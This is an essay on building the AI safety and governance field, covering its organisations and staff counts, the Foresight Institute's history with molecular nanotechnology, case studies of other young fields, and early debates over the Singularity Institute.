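# Building a field around advanced AI: what organisations have tried, and how it went

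## What field-building organisations do, and who they have been

Field-building, which funders also call capacity-building, aims to increase the number, skill and standing of the people who work on a problem. Since 1986, organisations have done this for technologies that did not yet exist. The first was molecular nanotechnology, which would assemble products atom by atom. The next was advanced AI, meaning AI that matches or exceeds skilled humans across most intellectual work. Most of the newer organisations work in AI safety, the research and practice aimed at keeping advanced AI from causing large-scale harm, or in AI governance, the study and making of the rules, institutions and agreements that steer AI. They teach courses, pay for research placements, place technical experts in government offices and make films for the public.

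### The parts of a field

A field has six parts. Its members agree on the questions, even when they disagree about the answers. They have a way to train new people. They share results through journals and conferences, or at least a forum. There are jobs that let people stay in the subject after their first grant runs out. There are funders who pay for the work. Outsiders, such as university departments, ministries and newspapers, accept that the members have expertise.

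AI safety had its questions and its forum long before the other parts of a field. *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, by Campos and Schiff, traces much of the field's vocabulary to two small institutes of the 2000s, whose staff popularised terms such as "alignment" (getting an AI system to pursue what people want) and "corrigibility" (its readiness to accept correction). The forum was a blog called LessWrong. Training came late, so funders had no degrees or standard curriculum to go by and had to back people who lacked the usual signs of competence. The field became widely recognised in 2023, when the heads of the leading AI companies signed a statement that ranked extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. A founder deciding what to build can start by asking which of the six parts is missing.

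Field-building differs from direct work, which is research, policy or engineering on the problem itself. For example, studying the internals of a language model to find out why it gives false answers is direct work, while running a course that prepares twenty people to do that research is field-building. Lobbying for a single measure is also different, because it ends when the measure is decided. The 2024 campaign for SB 1047, a California bill that would have put safety duties on developers of the largest AI models, ended when the governor vetoed it.

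Field-building overlaps with research and policy work. *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a guide from the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours, notes that an academic can spend most of the week on research and still train dozens of students, and that SB 1047 probably introduced many policymakers to AI safety. The difference lies in what the organisers of each activity would count as success.

The case for field-building is that one hour of it may enable many hours of direct work. How many depends on the counterfactual effect, the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the programme, which nobody observes directly. Suppose an organiser brings ten people into the field, and each had a 90% chance of arriving anyway. The organiser has added one career on average, which is about what he or she would have contributed by taking a research job. If each had a 50% chance, the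 same work adds five.

### Effective altruism and existential risk

Effective altruism helps explain why people funded this work so early. It is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to choose how to do the most good, and much of AI safety's money and staff came from it. Campos and Schiff date the name to a group of Oxford academics in 2011 and describe the movement as combining concerns about how to think better, how to give more efficiently, and how to secure a good long-run future for civilisation. Its members habitually ask the counterfactual question of what would have happened without a given grant or project. If Alice wins a grant to study a problem that ten other teams already study, they would say the grant achieved very little, since one of the ten would probably have found her result.

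An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A dictatorship that AI made impossible to overthrow could count even if everyone survived, while a war that killed hundreds of millions would not count if civilisation recovered.

Effective altruists compare problems by their scale, by how few people work on them and by how much an extra person could achieve. An existential catastrophe would mean losing all future generations as well as the present one, so by these criteria even a small probability of one outweighs most other problems. 80,000 Hours' *How AI could create the world's biggest problems* reports that in a 2022 forecasting tournament, AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at about 3%, while forecasters with strong track records put it at 0.38%. The estimates differed by a factor of about eight even though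 the two groups had been asked to persuade each other. Someone who thinks both numbers are far too high has little reason to want this field.

### Three audiences

The organisations serve the public, professionals and institutions. Each audience involves a different theory of change, meaning the steps by which an organisation expects its work to produce the result it wants.

For the public:

1. An organisation releases a film, book, podcast or open letter.
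2. People who had never considered the risk see it and follow the argument.
3. Enough of them care enough to vote, donate or write to a representative. *(Most likely to fail.)*
4. Politicians and companies respond.
5. Their response makes AI development safer.

It is easy for a viewer to agree that AI sounds dangerous, but acting on that concern competes with everything else in the viewer's life. Campos and Schiff observe that AI gets less public attention than climate change or animal welfare. They note that campaigners framed those issues early on as social problems, while AI safety began as a technical project led by an elite. Videos can still have an effect when most viewers don't act, because one in many thousands changes career. 80,000 Hours finds that podcasts and videos are often a person's first contact with the subject.

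For professionals:

1. A course, student group or adviser reaches a capable student or mid-career worker.
2. That person concludes that the problem is real and that he or she could help.
3. The newcomer trains, often through a fellowship, which is a paid placement of fixed length under a mentor or inside an institution.
4. An organisation with someone able to supervise the newcomer offers a job. *(Most likely to fail.)*
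5. The newcomer's work lowers the risk.

Some AI safety jobs draw hundreds of applicants, but 80,000 Hours says that typically only a small fraction have what the employer wants. The field has many people early in their careers and few experienced managers. More training does little for a graduate if nobody has time to supervise them. The fifth step can also go wrong, most obviously if the newcomer ends up in capabilities work, which makes AI systems more powerful whether or not it makes them safer.

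For institutions:

1. An organisation recruits people who understand the technology and teaches them how government works.
2. It places them in a legislature, ministry or agency.
3. They give sound advice while a decision is still open.
4. The officials who hold the power to decide act on the advice. *(Most likely to fail.)*
5. Regulators enforce the rule and developers comply.

Plenty of people seem willing to work on AI policy. According to 80,000 Hours, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, received thousands of applications for one round of its three-month policy fellowship, but heard from only a few qualified candidates when it was hiring someone to help run the programme. This suggests that people want to do policy work directly rather than support others doing it. The power to decide policy still rests with officials. California's governor vetoed SB 1047, an AI safety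 bill, after it had passed both houses of the legislature.

Field-builders can also do harm. They can steer people into worse work than they would otherwise have done, recruit someone who alienates allies, or put off the most able listeners, who have high standards and good alternatives. 80,000 Hours has seen all three and considers them much rarer than the good outcomes. But it concedes that people who walk away are hard to survey, which makes its assessment less reassuring because those people would know about the harms.

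### The organisations

The table lists fifteen organisations and their state in autumn 2026. Most of the founding years from 2000 onwards match those in McAleese (2025), *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, a count of the field's organisations and staff. Information on current programmes at MATS, GovAI and BlueDot Impact comes from cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026), a directory for applicants.

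| Organisation | Year | First aim | Main programme | Present state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foresight Institute | 1986 | Prepare society for molecular nanotechnology | Conferences, prizes, grants | Active; also funds AI safety work |
| Singularity Institute, now Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) | 2000 | Speed up the arrival of advanced AI | Theoretical research on controlling it | Turned from research to public advocacy in 2024 |
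| Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) | 2005 | Study existential risks at Oxford | Academic research | Closed in 2024 |
| Singularity University | 2008 | Teach leaders about fast-moving technologies | Residential courses | Sells executive education |
| 80,000 Hours | 2011 | Help graduates choose careers that do the most good | Advice, job board, podcast | Active; ranks AI as the most pressing problem |
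| Future of Life Institute (FLI) | 2014 | Reduce extreme risks from new technologies | Grants and open letters | Active in AI policy |
| Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving | 2017 | Find and fund the most effective giving | Grants | Largest funder of AI safety |
| Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) | 2018 | Study the governance of advanced AI, at first within FHI | Research and fellowships | Recruiting fellows for summer 2027 |
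| Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) | 2019 | Give US policymakers analysis of technology and security | Reports and data | Active at Georgetown University |
| MATS | 2021 | Pair new alignment researchers with mentors | 12-week research programme | Next cohort starts in January 2027 |
| BlueDot Impact | 2021 | Teach newcomers about major global risks | Online courses | Active; courses on AI strategy and governance |
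| Center for AI Safety (CAIS) | 2022 | Reduce large-scale risks from AI | Research and public statements | Active |
| Horizon Institute for Public Service | 2022 | Bring technical experts into US government | Policy fellowship | Active |
| PauseAI | 2023 | Win a halt to the most powerful AI training | Protests and volunteer lobbying | Active |
| Kairos | 2024 | Support student AI safety groups | Pathfinder Fellowship for organisers | Active |

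Sources disagree on one date, the founding of FHI, which Campos and Schiff put in 2003. The first-aim column is a poor guide to what an organisation later did. MIRI's founders, for example, at first wanted to speed up the technology whose dangers they have warned about since 2005.

### How many people work in AI safety

The best published count of AI safety staff is about 1,100 full-time equivalents in September 2025 (two half-time workers count as one). McAleese listed 70 technical organisations, with about 600 active staff, and 49 non-technical ones, with about 500. He found them through Google and an AI research tool, visited their websites and estimated the staff of each. For the non-technical organisations, he also had to guess what fraction of the staff worked on AI safety. The totals in his text and tables differ by a few per cent, which is small compared with the other uncertainties.

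Earlier counts were much lower. In *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers*, McAleese (2022) collected estimates of 100 to 200 technical researchers, and his own total that year was 400, technical and non-technical combined. *New 80,000 Hours estimate of the number of people working on reducing AI risk* (2023) also gives 400, with a 90% interval from 200 to 1,000, plus perhaps 800 people in complementary roles.

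Defensible estimates of the field's growth rate range from 20% to 55% a year, and the middle of that range seems most likely. McAleese fits 21% a year for technical staff and roughly 30% for non-technical staff. Those figures are probably too low, because his model gives every organisation its 2025 headcount from the year it opened, which overstates the field's early size. For example, it counts 30 safety researchers at Google DeepMind in 2010. His totals of 400 people in 2022 and 1,100 in 2025 imply growth of 40% a year, though part of that rise must come from a more thorough search. 80,000 Hours estimates growth of 3,000% over eight years, or about 54% a year, from a few dozen full-time people in 2017.

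It is hard to tell how much of this field-builders caused, because ChatGPT's release in late 2022 would have drawn people in regardless. 80,000 Hours reports that when Coefficient Giving surveyed several hundred people in the field, over 60% named a specific field-building project among the most important influences on their path. This is decent evidence that the projects mattered to those who stayed, but Coefficient Giving funds such projects, and people are not good at saying what they would have done otherwise.

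The headcount covers people at organisations that present themselves as working on AI safety. It misses academics who work on the same problems under another label, and many Chinese groups. A commenter from the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley told McAleese that his centre had about 18 technical staff, where the table listed 10. A researcher at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence thought its figure was too high, and that perhaps a quarter of the 25 staff listed belonged in the count. Coverage of field-building organisations is also patchy. MATS is in the technical table, with 20 staff, but 80,000 Hours, BlueDot Impact, Horizon and Kairos are in neither table.

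The frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models, may account for the largest gap. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, argued that their safety staff might fit on one transatlantic flight. Mentat's summary of her column, *Safety's rounding error*, gives the tally as roughly 373 of more than 11,000 people at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. McAleese counts 105 at the same four companies, with none at xAI. Six months of hiring is unlikely to explain so wide a gap, though Olson and McAleese may well define safety work differently.

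Figures from the training programmes also suggest that the field has more than 1,100 people. 80,000 Hours credits BlueDot Impact with nearly 1,000 former students now in full-time AI safety roles, which would be almost everyone in a field of 1,100. Kairos and Constellation, which runs a shared workspace in Berkeley, expect programmes to train around 2,000 research fellows in 2026 alone, nearly double the 1,100 figure.

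So the 1,100 is best read as a minimum. 80,000 Hours estimates that a few thousand people work on all the most serious risks from advanced AI. Benjamin Todd, who co-founded the charity, is fairly confident that "thousands rather than tens of thousands" work on misalignment, the risk that AI systems pursue goals their makers did not intend. Neither has published a list to support the estimate, and newer estimates that the charity commissioned remain unpublished. For comparison, the Nature Conservancy, one environmental charity, employs 3,000 to 4,000 people.

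## Starting a field before the technology exists

The Foresight Institute has spent forty years preparing people for technologies that do not yet exist. It popularised the word "nanotechnology" and drew Nobel laureates to its conferences. The US government then spent billions on nanotechnology, but not on the kind the institute's founders had in mind.

### The book and the institute

K. Eric Drexler, an engineer at MIT, published *Engines of Creation* in 1986 and founded Foresight the same year with his wife, Christine Peterson. The book's central idea was the assembler, a molecular-scale machine that would build things by putting reactive molecules exactly where they should bond. Drexler had outlined how to build such machines in a 1981 paper. Engineers would redesign proteins, which cells already use as molecular machinery, and then use each generation of machines to build a more capable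 one.

Drexler expected assemblers to cure most diseases, make manufacturing cheap and clean, and open space to settlement. He also thought they could be catastrophic. Assemblers that copied themselves might spread like microbes that nothing could kill (the "gray goo" problem), and governments could use the technology for war or oppression. He thought a ban would only drive the work into secrecy or abroad. His alternatives included sealed laboratories for dangerous experiments, assemblers that could make only approved products, and open development by a large consortium.

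In its own history, the Foresight Institute describes its purpose as securing the benefits of these technologies while avoiding harm from carelessness, malice or accident. So from the start it both promoted molecular nanotechnology and warned about it.

Foresight's early work consisted of newsletters, briefing papers and meetings. MIT Technology Review's *Moses of the Nanoworld* (1999) puts attendance at the first conference, in October 1989, at about 150. More than half the talks covered policy, the theory of computation, the consequences for society or Drexler's assemblers, rather than laboratory science. Foresight invited only leading researchers to its 1991 conference, so that they could meet possible collaborators from other disciplines. It held a separate meeting in 1992 for entrepreneurs, policymakers, students and investors. Seventeen more technical conferences followed between 1993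 and 2014.

The judges of Foresight's Feynman Prizes could evidently recognise good science. The prizes are named after Richard Feynman, the physicist who in a 1959 lecture imagined building things atom by atom. Foresight gave the first to Charles Musgrave, a doctoral student, for modelling a molecular tool. The second, in 1995, went to Nadrian Seeman, a chemist who had started a new branch of nanotechnology by building cubes out of DNA. Fraser Stoddart won one in 2007 and shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 2016. A separate $250,000 prize, set up in 1996 for a working nanoscale robotic arm and computing device, was still unclaimed two decades later.

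Foresight wrote the safety guidelines between 2000 and 2006 with the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing, where Drexler was a research fellow. This was late, since he had described the dangers fourteen years before the work began. The guidelines did not restrain anyone, because no one could build an assembler.

### How Foresight lost the word

Drexler popularised the word "nanotechnology", but a Japanese researcher, Norio Taniguchi, had coined it in 1974 for very precise machining. In November 1987, when Foresight was a year old, a British trade journal reported on public funding for nanotechnology and defined it by size, as work with dimensions or tolerances between 0.1 and 100 nanometres (billionths of a metre). Drexler defined it as the ability to put every atom in its intended place. A sunscreen with very small particles counts under the British definition but not under Drexler's, because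 nobody chose where each atom went.

The size definition suited scientists who already worked with small things, because they could adopt the new word without changing their research. The news site Nanotechnology Now says the meaning shifted almost immediately after the book came out. By 1992 Drexler was calling his own programme "molecular nanotechnology" or "molecular manufacturing" to tell it apart from everyone else's.

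The same scientists then came to Foresight's conferences. About 300 people registered for the November 1998 meeting, including more than 120 from universities or government laboratories and about 40 from corporate research groups. The keynote speaker was Steven Chu, a Nobel laureate in physics, and the National Science Foundation sponsored a forum. By most measures this was the success the institute had worked for. Drexler spent his lunchtime speech attacking his critics and insisted there was no real controversy over who was right. Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate in chemistry who had attended two of the earlier meetings, told MIT Technology Review that Drexler had become "almost a bystander" as the science at the meetings improved.

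Federal funding went to nanotechnology as defined by size. President Clinton launched the National Nanotechnology Initiative in 2000 to coordinate research across government agencies. By 2004, according to the historian W. Patrick McCray, federal agencies were distributing almost a billion dollars a year.

Drexler's supporters had one more chance in 2003, when Congress was writing a law to increase nanotechnology funding. An early version ordered a study of whether molecular manufacturing was feasible, with a timeline and research agenda if it was. The final version instead ordered a study of something chemists had already achieved, "molecular self-assembly", in which molecules arrange themselves. The New Atlantis, a journal about technology and society, reported in 2004 that an official of the NanoBusiness Alliance, the industry's trade body, had admitted approaching Senator John McCain's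 staff to get the original study removed. The Alliance's president had mocked people who suspected this. The New Atlantis later reported that no federal research money had gone to Drexler's kind of nanotechnology, not even to the exploratory experiments that the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, had called for in 2006.

### The Drexler–Smalley exchange

In December 2003, days before the law was signed, the chemists' magazine *Chemical & Engineering News* printed four letters between Drexler and Smalley. Baum (2003), in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*, introduced them as two of nanotechnology's biggest advocates. Both thought its potential was enormous, but they disagreed about whether anyone could build an assembler.

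Smalley had argued in *Scientific American* in 2001 that an assembler would need fingers to hold each atom during a reaction. Fingers are themselves made of atoms, so they would be too fat to fit into the space where the reaction happens. They would also be too sticky, because an atom that bonded to a finger might not come off.

Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. His machines would position whole reactive molecules, whose atoms stay bonded to each other without being held. Enzymes and ribosomes, the molecular machines in living cells, already do precise chemistry without fingers.

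Smalley focused on the comparison with enzymes. If the assembler works like an enzyme, he wrote, it needs water and can't make anything that is unstable in water. Biology can make wood and bone, but not silicon crystals, steel, or most of what modern technology depends on. If the assembler works without water, Drexler would have to explain a kind of chemistry that chemists had missed for centuries.

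Drexler's design did not use water. In his desktop factory, conveyors and positioning devices would bring molecules together in a set orientation. Reactive molecules would meet only where the machine placed them, which would prevent most unwanted side reactions. He claimed that for well-chosen molecules this could work millions of times a second, as reliably as a computer's switches. He referred Smalley to the calculations in *Nanosystems*, his 1992 technical book. If one pairing of molecules gave the wrong product, an engineer could choose different molecules or a different target.

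Smalley answered that pushing two molecules together usually does produce a reaction, but rarely the one you want. The atoms have to move along a particular path through many dimensions, and a robot arm controls only a few. Guiding them would take a tool much like an enzyme, which again needs a liquid. He suspected that Drexler's machines could reliably perform only "a very, very short list" of reactions.

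Drexler made the stronger argument about fingers. It was still unclear how many useful reactions a machine can drive by position alone, and neither man had the experiments to settle that question. Drexler had calculations for a design nobody had built, and Smalley had a chemist's general experience of how reactions go wrong. That experience is a good reason to doubt that assemblers are possible, but it falls well short of proving that they aren't. The deleted study could have narrowed the dispute.

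Smalley ended by telling Drexler, "You and people around you have scared our children." He had recently spoken to about 700 pupils near Houston, and in nearly half of the 30 essays he read beforehand, the pupils took self-replicating nanobots for granted.

### Why the field went to others

The main explanation is that the science was weak. George Whitesides, a Harvard chemist, told MIT Technology Review that enthusiasm for most of Drexler's ideas was, if anything, falling as people learned more about building at the nanoscale. Drexler took living cells as proof that molecular factories are possible. The physicist Richard Jones disputes this in *Feynman, Drexler, and the National Nanotechnology Initiative*, a post on Soft Machines. He argues that a ribosome is poor evidence for a molecular assembly line because a cell's machines work in water, where physics at that scale is so different that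 they operate on different principles from gears and conveyor belts. Researchers have since used scanning microscopes to push atoms into reacting, roughly as Drexler hoped, but Jones judges the method harder and less useful so far than people expected.

By 2005 Foresight itself had reached a related conclusion, that the lack of a clear path from existing research to advanced nanotechnology was a major obstacle. In 2007 it published a technical roadmap it had written with the research organisation Battelle and several dozen contributors. The roadmap gave experimenters something to work from, but it came 21 years after the book.

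Still, if the science was weak, it is odd that anyone lobbied against a study that would have shown it. Drexler (2004), in *Nanotechnology*, blamed a coalition of people who feared that public worry about dangerous machines would put their grants at risk. The admission about McCain's staff supports him. But Jones estimates that only a quarter to a third of the world's nanotechnology was being done in the United States, and says that the American quarrel wasn't relevant in China, Korea or Japan. If lobbying in Washington had been the main obstacle, some other government would probably have taken up molecular manufacturing.

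Alarm about nanotechnology certainly made things worse. Foresight, in its own history, calls gray goo a major impediment to getting scientists to take Drexler seriously. Smalley believed that talk of dangers threatened public support for the whole field, and he had recent examples in a 2000 essay by Bill Joy, a prominent computer scientist, and a 2002 thriller by Michael Crichton. But the timing limits how much alarm can explain, because the word "nanotechnology" had begun to change its meaning in 1987, and Whitesides was unimpressed a year before Joy's essay.

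Foresight also both promoted nanotechnology and warned of its dangers. A chemist who accepted its account would be expected to deliver machines he had no idea how to build, and would be blamed for dangers he thought impossible. The promise and the warning rested on the same disputed claim about assemblers, so each made that claim more irritating to people who doubted it. Drexler's role advising a company that froze the dead in the hope of reviving them did not help. But scientists and politicians will tolerate a lot of promotion, and extravagant hopes seem to have been acceptable when they came without warnings about gray goo. Reason's *The Smaller the Better* opens with a promise of a world without hunger or disease, made by someone other than Drexler.

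Drexler's programme would probably have received too little federal money anyway, because he could not tell experimenters what to do next. Fear and lobbying then prevented an inexpensive study that might have improved its position. The bad feeling arose partly because Drexler's popular book appeared six years before his technical one. When *Whole Earth Review* ran a critique by Garfinkel (1990), a science journalist, the magazine introduced it as a relief after years without a technical challenge reaching the public.

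Foresight still helped build a large field, although it had little say in what that field became. Smalley wrote in the same exchange that reading *Engines of Creation* had led him into nanotechnology. *My Visit to the Foresight Institute*, a researcher's account of its archive, describes two packed file drawers of press clippings going back to 1986, and argues that this coverage helped make the federal initiative possible.

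### What Foresight does now

Foresight has moved much of its effort to AI. Drexler had written in 1986 about machines that would automate engineering design, and the theme of a 2010 Foresight conference was the combination of AI and molecular manufacturing. In 2017, Foresight started a fellowship programme for researchers working on undervalued technologies. Drexler went to the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, where he worked on risks from AI, according to the EA Forum's *Eric Drexler*.

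In 2025 Foresight Institute's *AI for Safety and Science Nodes in Berlin and the Bay Area* announced two "nodes", in San Francisco and Berlin, which offer grants, desks and computing power. It listed seven areas, from automated cyberdefence to longevity research, and still included molecular nanotechnology. The two nodes opened in 2026. A third, in Cape Town, is a joint project with the Cape Institute for Safe AI. Foresight says it is worried that computing power, talent and decisions about AI are becoming concentrated in too few hands.

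Foresight Institute's current call, *AI for Science & Safety Nodes*, closes on 31 October 2026 and typically offers $30,000 to $100,000 per project. It funds work on computers owned by individuals or communities, ways for people and AI systems to coordinate and be held to account, and AI-driven science. Among other things, applicants must show how their work reduces existential risk from AI and what they can finish in one to three years, and must publish their code and data. The listings site fundsforNGOs puts the programme's funding at about $3 million a year, enough for about thirty grants of $100,000.

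Past grantees include the research-training programme MATS and Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety. So Foresight now gives money and space to people who lead their own fields, and no longer needs them to accept one engineer's design. It is too early to say what the nodes have achieved.

### Older fields

Muehlhauser (2017), in *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth*, asked how donors had built other young fields. He wrote it for Open Philanthropy, which had begun funding research on AI risk and wanted precedents. He found that most of the obvious methods, such as workshops, fellowships, professorships and research centres, had been tried and often worked. This finding may be too optimistic, since historians write more books about fields that grew than about fields that died. He also stressed that he had studied only bioethics in any depth.

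Bioethics grew fast. From the 1960s, heart transplants and research scandals raised ethical questions that American doctors mostly didn't want to spend time on. Philosophers and theologians took them up, and foundations and public bodies funded the first institutes, spending perhaps $10 million to $20 million by the end of the 1970s. In 1972 none of the 94 American medical schools that answered a survey required a course in medical ethics, but by 1984, 84% did. This funding came when courts and government commissions needed experts and no established profession was competing for the job.

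American geriatric medicine already had journals, textbooks and professional societies by the early 1980s, but it was small for a country with so many people approaching old age. The John A. Hartford Foundation dropped most of its other work to expand the field. It paid for research centres, doctoral students, new curricula, and training for doctors, nurses and social workers. It also worked with grantees to get questions on geriatrics into medical licensing exams. This was clever because exam questions give medical schools a reason to teach the subject even after a grant has ended.

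By 2012, after about thirty years, the Hartford foundation had made 560 grants worth $451 million. Muehlhauser has little doubt that the field would have grown much more slowly without it, though some projects disappointed and he found it hard to judge whether the money was well spent. His main source was an interview with Norman Volk of the foundation, so his account calls for some caution. Hartford's task was also much easier than Foresight's, because no doctor disputed that old people existed.

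**The conservative legal movement.** Here Muehlhauser relies on *The Rise of the Conservative Legal Movement* (2008), by the political scientist Steven Teles. American conservatives in the 1970s thought that liberals dominated the law schools and the courts. They first responded by setting up regional law firms to fight cases in what they saw as the public interest. The firms mostly reacted to what liberals did. They also depended on local businessmen, who tended to abandon free-market principles when a regulation favoured them.

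In 1980 Michael Horowitz wrote a blunt report for the Scaife Foundation, one of the movement's funders. He told conservatives to organise by issue, depend less on business, compete for students at the universities and plan for the long term. In response, several foundations moved their money to the Federalist Society, a network of conservative law students and lawyers that runs debates and conferences, and to new law firms. Unlike the earlier firms, these went on to win important cases at the Supreme Court.

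The academic branch, law and economics, started doing well earlier. It studies the economic effects of legal rules and began at the University of Chicago in the 1940s. Henry Manne, a law professor, raised money for seminars that taught economics to law professors and judges, and by 1990, 40% of federal judges had attended one. The Olin Foundation then paid for programmes at elite law schools, which pressured other schools to follow. From 1985 to 1989, it and other conservative foundations spent at least $4.45 million on this, a small sum for what it achieved. Law and economics took about forty years to go from the first work in Chicago to acceptance in the law schools.

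Teles credits the funders' honesty about failure, their willingness to back new organisations, and their patience with results that no one could measure quickly. He says judges came to Manne's seminars because they found them stimulating, and that the useful networks were a by-product. He warns against copying the movement's institutions, because they addressed problems that conservatives had at the time. The movement also had an advantage that few new fields have, since many of its ideas suited wealthy donors.

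**Cryonics** is the practice of freezing people after death in the hope that later medicine can revive them. It began in the 1960s, and by the time of Muehlhauser's study, companies had preserved only about 250 people. The field survived largely on donations, but it never became part of mainstream medicine or attracted much scientific interest.

Muehlhauser sees the same pattern in cryonics and molecular nanotechnology. Advocates went to the popular press before doing much technical work, and they dismissed scientists in neighbouring fields, who then worked to keep them out. Mike Darwin, a cryonicist, recounts that cryobiologists (who study living tissue at low temperatures) called his colleagues frauds, changed a professional society's rules to exclude them and threatened to boycott the only supplier of suitable storage vessels. Darwin may be biased. The simpler explanation for the field's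 slow growth is that nobody has shown that a frozen person can be revived, and Muehlhauser accepts that this might be enough to explain it. But a field whose central claim is unproven has the most to lose by insulting sceptical experts, because it needs them to test that claim.

### A founder's first choices

A broad, attractive name for the field attracts press coverage and funding, and it lets scientists join without giving up their own research. It also lets them redefine the field, as they did with nanotechnology. A narrow term such as "molecular manufacturing" is harder to redefine, but partly because fewer people want to use it. A founder who would be unhappy to see most of the money go to nearer-term work should probably accept the narrow term and slower growth. An organisation's own name can also become a poor fit if its work changes. For a time in the 2000s Foresight called itself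 the Foresight Nanotech Institute, a name that would not suit its current work funding AI safety.

Because Hartford concentrated on one field, it could work on everything from doctoral training to licensing exams. That makes sense when the need is certain and the money will last for decades. A technology that does not exist may arrive late or never, and an organisation with a wider remit can turn to other work, as Foresight did. But outsiders judge such an organisation by its least respectable interest, which for Foresight in the 1990s was cryonics.

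There is a case for an organisation to promote a technology as well as warn about it. People fear a technology only if they believe it will be powerful, and Drexler argued that the dangers were a reason for the United States and its allies to do the research first. An organisation that only warns will also struggle to win support from the people building the technology. But one that does both has an interest in making the technology sound imminent, and sceptics will notice. It also looks inconsistent if it changes its mind, as the Singularity Institute did after setting out to speed up advanced AI. Separate organisations for promoting and warning seem safer, though some critics say that even warnings alone speed a technology up.

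Mainstream allies who join early bring criticism while it is still easy to act on, along with students, laboratories and credibility. They also bring their own priorities, and the mainstream researchers Foresight invited in ended up taking over the field. Waiting protects the original idea, but the experience of cryonics suggests that researchers in neighbouring fields may turn hostile if they first hear of a new field from the newspapers. The case for seeking allies early is stronger, provided that the founder has work for them to do. Drexler published his popular book in 1986, Foresight held its first research conference in 1989, Drexler's technical book followed in 1992, and Foresight released its roadmap in 2007. A founder starting today would do better to write the roadmap first, show it to the most sceptical experts who will read it, and leave the popular book until they have replied.

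## Getting scientists to take AI risk seriously

In 2010 AI risk had much the same trouble with scientists as molecular nanotechnology, because its advocates made a dramatic claim with little technical work to support it. The charity evaluator GiveWell (2010) thought AI carried enormous risks and regretted that so many people laughed off discussion of them. But it didn't think donors could do much good by giving to the Singularity Institute, a charity that had warned about those risks since 2005.

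By 2017 professors and company researchers were signing a statement about existential risk from AI. The Singularity Institute, which worked outside the universities, and the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), which was part of one, had both tried to persuade them to take this risk seriously. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), which came last, collected the signatures.

### The Singularity Institute

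Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on AI, founded the institute in 2000 to build advanced AI. He and his colleagues later concluded that such a system would probably wipe out humanity unless its makers first worked out how to give it goals compatible with human ones. They called an AI with compatible goals "Friendly", and hoped to develop a mathematical theory of Friendliness and perhaps build the AI themselves.

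That required mathematicians and money. The institute had few mathematicians and little money, so it spent most of its time looking for supporters. Yudkowsky wrote more than a million words of essays on clear thinking, known as the Sequences, which became the core of LessWrong. From 2006 the institute also ran the Singularity Summit, a yearly conference for scientists, investors and futurists. Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder who supported the institute, told GiveWell (2011) that the Summit was valuable for discussing and spreading the institute's ideas. The Summit brought in at least one major donor and the philosopher David Chalmers, who wrote academic papers on the subject.

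The Summits did less to win agreement. The investor Peter Thiel and the inventor Ray Kurzweil were the institute's best-known supporters, but a critic who watched both speak there thought neither shared its views. Some of the institute's other projects had little to do with AI. When Karnofsky (2011) asked its staff to list all their projects, one was a panel of eminent experts to interpret research on topics such as nutrition.

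### Karnofsky's critique

Holden Karnofsky, who then ran GiveWell with a colleague, was the critic at the Summits. He set out his case against the institute in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (Karnofsky 2012), which he posted on LessWrong, where the institute's supporters would read it. He thought the institute's work would most likely have no effect, and that if it did have one, it would increase the danger. Yudkowsky and the institute's new executive director, Luke Muehlhauser, answered for the institute. Muehlhauser, who later wrote the case studies of young fields for Open Philanthropy, gave his main answer in *Reply to Holden on the Singularity Institute* (Muehlhauser 2012).

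Karnofsky first objected that even a "Friendly" AI would be extraordinarily dangerous. If the institute finished its theory, believed its proof was airtight, and had 100 of the world's best-qualified people check it, he would still put the chance of catastrophe above 90%. Cryptographers have had decades of practice at proving systems secure, and they still find mistakes in the proofs or in the definition of "secure". With an all-powerful AI, there would be no second attempt. Muehlhauser agreed that the problem was this hard and suggested more ways to fail. But he pointed out that a theory could reduce the risk without removing it, which was all the institute had claimed. The objection therefore mattered only if there was a safer way to build advanced AI.

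Karnofsky thought advanced AI could be built more safely as a tool than as an agent. Google Maps is a tool in his sense, because it scores possible routes and displays the best one, and the driver decides whether to take it. An agent would carry out the best-scoring action itself. Almost all software can run as a tool, so he expected that advanced AI could too, and that people could then use it to study how to make agents safe. He argued that by assuming advanced AI would be an agent, the institute was encouraging the more dangerous design.

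Yudkowsky replied that calling a system a tool does not make it much easier to specify correctly, and a badly specified tool could do just as much damage. Muehlhauser added that agents would be more powerful, so even if six teams built only tools, a seventh might build an agent. A systems administrator who commented on Karnofsky's post said that in his ordinary work he writes a program that answers a question, and once it answers reliably, he lets it act without asking him. Language models have also developed from chatbots into agents, so Karnofsky was right that useful tools would come first, as was the institute in expecting them to become agents.

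Karnofsky's third objection was that the institute had prepared for one specific future. He argued that more limited AI might change the world so much before advanced AI arrived that any theory written in 2012 would be useless. He compared the work to designing Facebook before anyone had built a computer. Muehlhauser answered that the institute wanted a team of experts who would, among other things, judge which research was likely to stay relevant. This was a weak reply because it justified hiring clever people but didn't defend the theory they were supposed to write. Karnofsky looks mostly right, since the institute eventually gave up most of its theoretical research, though parts of its vocabulary survived.

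Some supporters had told Karnofsky that the stakes justified a donation even if the institute had only a tiny chance of success. He rejected this argument, and so did Yudkowsky, who thought the chance was not tiny. Karnofsky advised donors who cared about extinction to put their money in a fund and wait for a better organisation.

He also doubted that the institute was competent:

| Objection | Reply | Changes the institute reported |
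|---|---|---|
| It had published a great deal but never argued its case clearly | Partly true; clear writing takes time and money | A plain-language introduction and a list of open research problems |
| No impressive endorsements | It had not tried very hard to get any | Began to seek them |
| It avoided tests of its own ability | Commercial products would distract it, and forecasts thirty years ahead are slow to check | A strategic plan and monthly progress reports |
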